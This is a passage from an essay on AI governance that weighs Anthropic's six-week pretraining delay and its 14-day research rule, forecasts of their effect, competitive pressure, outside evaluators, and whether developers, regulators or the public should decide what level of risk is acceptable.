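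Anthropic followed the same pattern when it delayed the next model's pretraining from November to January. It chose a higher standard of security and alignment, decided that it had not yet met that standard, and will decide when it has. Amodei said the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company also decides when its misuse filters have improved enough to resume the general release of new frontier models.

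These decisions took staff as well as time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks its model's figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic's research and development continues during the delay. The estimate does not cover the delay's main purposes. If Anthropic used the six weeks to prevent the theft of its model, the benefit could be large even though dangerous capabilities arrived almost as soon.

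Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research for the first 14 days after training it. Although 14 days is shorter than six weeks, this rule may slow progress more, because the company would repeat the wait with every such model. The AI Futures Project predicts that if Anthropic kept the rule while AI increasingly sped up its own development, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would arrive 37 days later.

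Outsiders therefore did not rank the two measures in order of length. A developer that reports only the weeks or revenue it has given up leaves out how much harm the sacrifice prevents, which is the figure the public most needs.

Better estimates would not settle every dispute, because people can agree on how many days a measure gains and still disagree about whether that is enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei has offered to slow to 85. Häggström wants the car to stop. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might build it first.

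The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI company and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The statement came out shortly before Anthropic's stock-market debut on 19 November, so it could not have taken account of the training delay that Amodei announced on 30 November. But the dropped commitments are a good reason to doubt any limit that a developer both sets and enforces, because the developer can remove it.

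Outsiders also cannot easily check a voluntary delay. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public claim if it were false. The possibility of exposure is a deterrent, but it depends on an employee's willingness to risk their job.

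### Slowing down alone

A developer that gives up capability may lose customers to a rival that does not. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. Their statement describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories were self-selected, so they may not represent their colleagues, but they know the pressure at first hand.

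A developer can feel this pressure even if it cares only about safety. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on the LessWrong post, imagines a company that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance if somebody else does. If it stopped alone, it would expect to make the world less safe. Its rival may believe the same about itself, though at least one of them must be wrong. Suppose both also think the chance would be 90% if they slowed down together. Each would prefer that, but neither would slow down first.

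Amodei argues that competition can also raise standards. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) acknowledges that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom.

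Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement of the training delay. This is weak evidence that caution benefits a company financially, because investors may have expected a six-week delay to lose the company few sales, and rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption were circulating that weekend. A two-year delay would be a much better test.

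With legal limits, a careful company would not have to slow down alone. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside each company. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that he also favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Under such a law, a developer would still propose its safeguards, but somebody else could reject them.

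The choice of evaluator then matters a lot. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would either earn about as much as its staff, paid by people invested in the company's success, or earn far less and eventually apply to work there. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that monitoring fails without the threat of heavy fines. He expects evaluators without that legal backing to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed.

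Karpf offers no measurements of how AI evaluators behave, and Anthropic had barely begun to work with such evaluators when he wrote. His objection also suggests a partial remedy. The law could make every developer pay into a common fund and have a public body appoint the evaluators, so that no company could dismiss one whose findings it disliked. Evaluators might still hope for a later job at a company they had evaluated, so the law might also need to make them wait before taking one.

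### Legitimacy and knowledge

Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that whoever judges a risk acceptable needs "civic legitimacy" as well as technical skill, meaning that the public should have good reason to accept their right to decide. How much discrimination to tolerate in recruitment software is a political question, and knowing how the software works does not answer it. They cite the European Commission's view, from 2000, that judging what level of risk is acceptable for society is "an eminently political responsibility".

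According to this argument, developers are badly placed to give the final approval, and so are the bodies that write technical standards. Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe those bodies as made up mostly of industry insiders with little experience of human rights. Courts have the constitutional authority to weigh one person's interests against another's, but critics doubt that judges can assess the design of complex products. Some also think that the legal standard of the "reasonable person" only disguises a judge's own preferences.

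Fraser and Bello y Villarino propose that a public body issue guidance and give the people affected a say in it. Inviting comments would not be enough to achieve this. They cite research by Christine Galvagna, who found that civil society groups often lack the money to take part in writing standards, do not qualify for membership, have little influence when they do take part, or do not know how the process works. She recommends funding individuals' attendance and a central hub to support them. Without such support, responses to a consultation would come mainly from companies that can afford to send staff.

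The usual objection is that regulators know too little. A developer can test a model for months before an official sees it, and can pay specialists far more than a regulator can. Legislatures are also slow. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The British panel on nuclear risk gives this complaint some support, since it ran months late even though nuclear technology changes far more slowly than AI.

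Governments can act faster in an emergency. Parekh (2026) writes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. But an official who can remove a product overnight can also do so for bad reasons. Amodei accepts that the government should be able to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk, but wants a well-defined process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still thinks government control is "better than trusting the companies" to weigh their own risks in the public interest.

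The objection about knowledge is strongest when regulators have to propose the number. An official who had never seen the warehouse would probably not think of trying setting C, or know that it loses £40,000 compared with B. Approving a number requires less knowledge. Once the company has supplied the table, a regulator can decide whether £2 of task value is too much to pay to avoid £1 of injuries, and the company's engineers have no special expertise on that question.

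But whoever fills in the table can influence the choice. Under a disproportion factor of 10, the company has to move from C to D because that step has a ratio of 8. If the company reported that the step would prevent £5,000 of injuries instead of £10,000, the ratio would rise to 16 and the regulator would let it stay on C. The regulator therefore needs a way to check the figures, through its own tests, access to accident records or evaluators inside the company.

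### Evidence that would favour one candidate

HSE bases its value for loss of life partly on what members of the public would pay for a little more safety. Researchers could ask the public about capability loss in a similar way. They could show a panel several settings of a real filter, with the attacks it blocks and the harmless requests it refuses at each, and ask which setting they would choose.

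A good study would vary the role participants imagine themselves in. Researchers could ask a randomly chosen third how much a car they own should slow down for puddles, and another third how much a car should slow down when it passes them as they walk. The rest would choose without knowing whether they would be the passenger or the pedestrian. If all three groups picked nearly the same speed, a survey of users would be good enough, and developers could leave more of the choice to users. A large gap between the first two groups would be a strong reason to give bystanders a formal say. If the pedestrians still wanted cars to crawl after seeing how much longer every journey would take, that would also be a reason not to let bystanders decide alone.

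The case for trusting developers depends on their record. Outsiders could compare the harm a company predicted before each release with the incidents that followed, and count how often it kept to a limit when doing so lost it money. Anthropic could provide a little of this evidence in January by publishing the standard it required for pretraining, its results, and its reasons for starting or waiting. Developers would have a stronger case for more freedom if their forecasts were accurate and they kept to their limits even at a financial loss, but repeatedly relaxing those limits just before a profitable release would favour requiring outside approval.

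Regulators should face a similar test. A public body could receive the same data as the developer and record its own forecast before a release. If its forecasts were much worse than the developer's, the objection that regulators know too little would be right, at least until the body hired better staff. If they were about as good, the developer would have little remaining basis for claiming the final decision. Researchers could test courts by checking whether companies change their safeguards, or only their paperwork, after a judgment against one of them.
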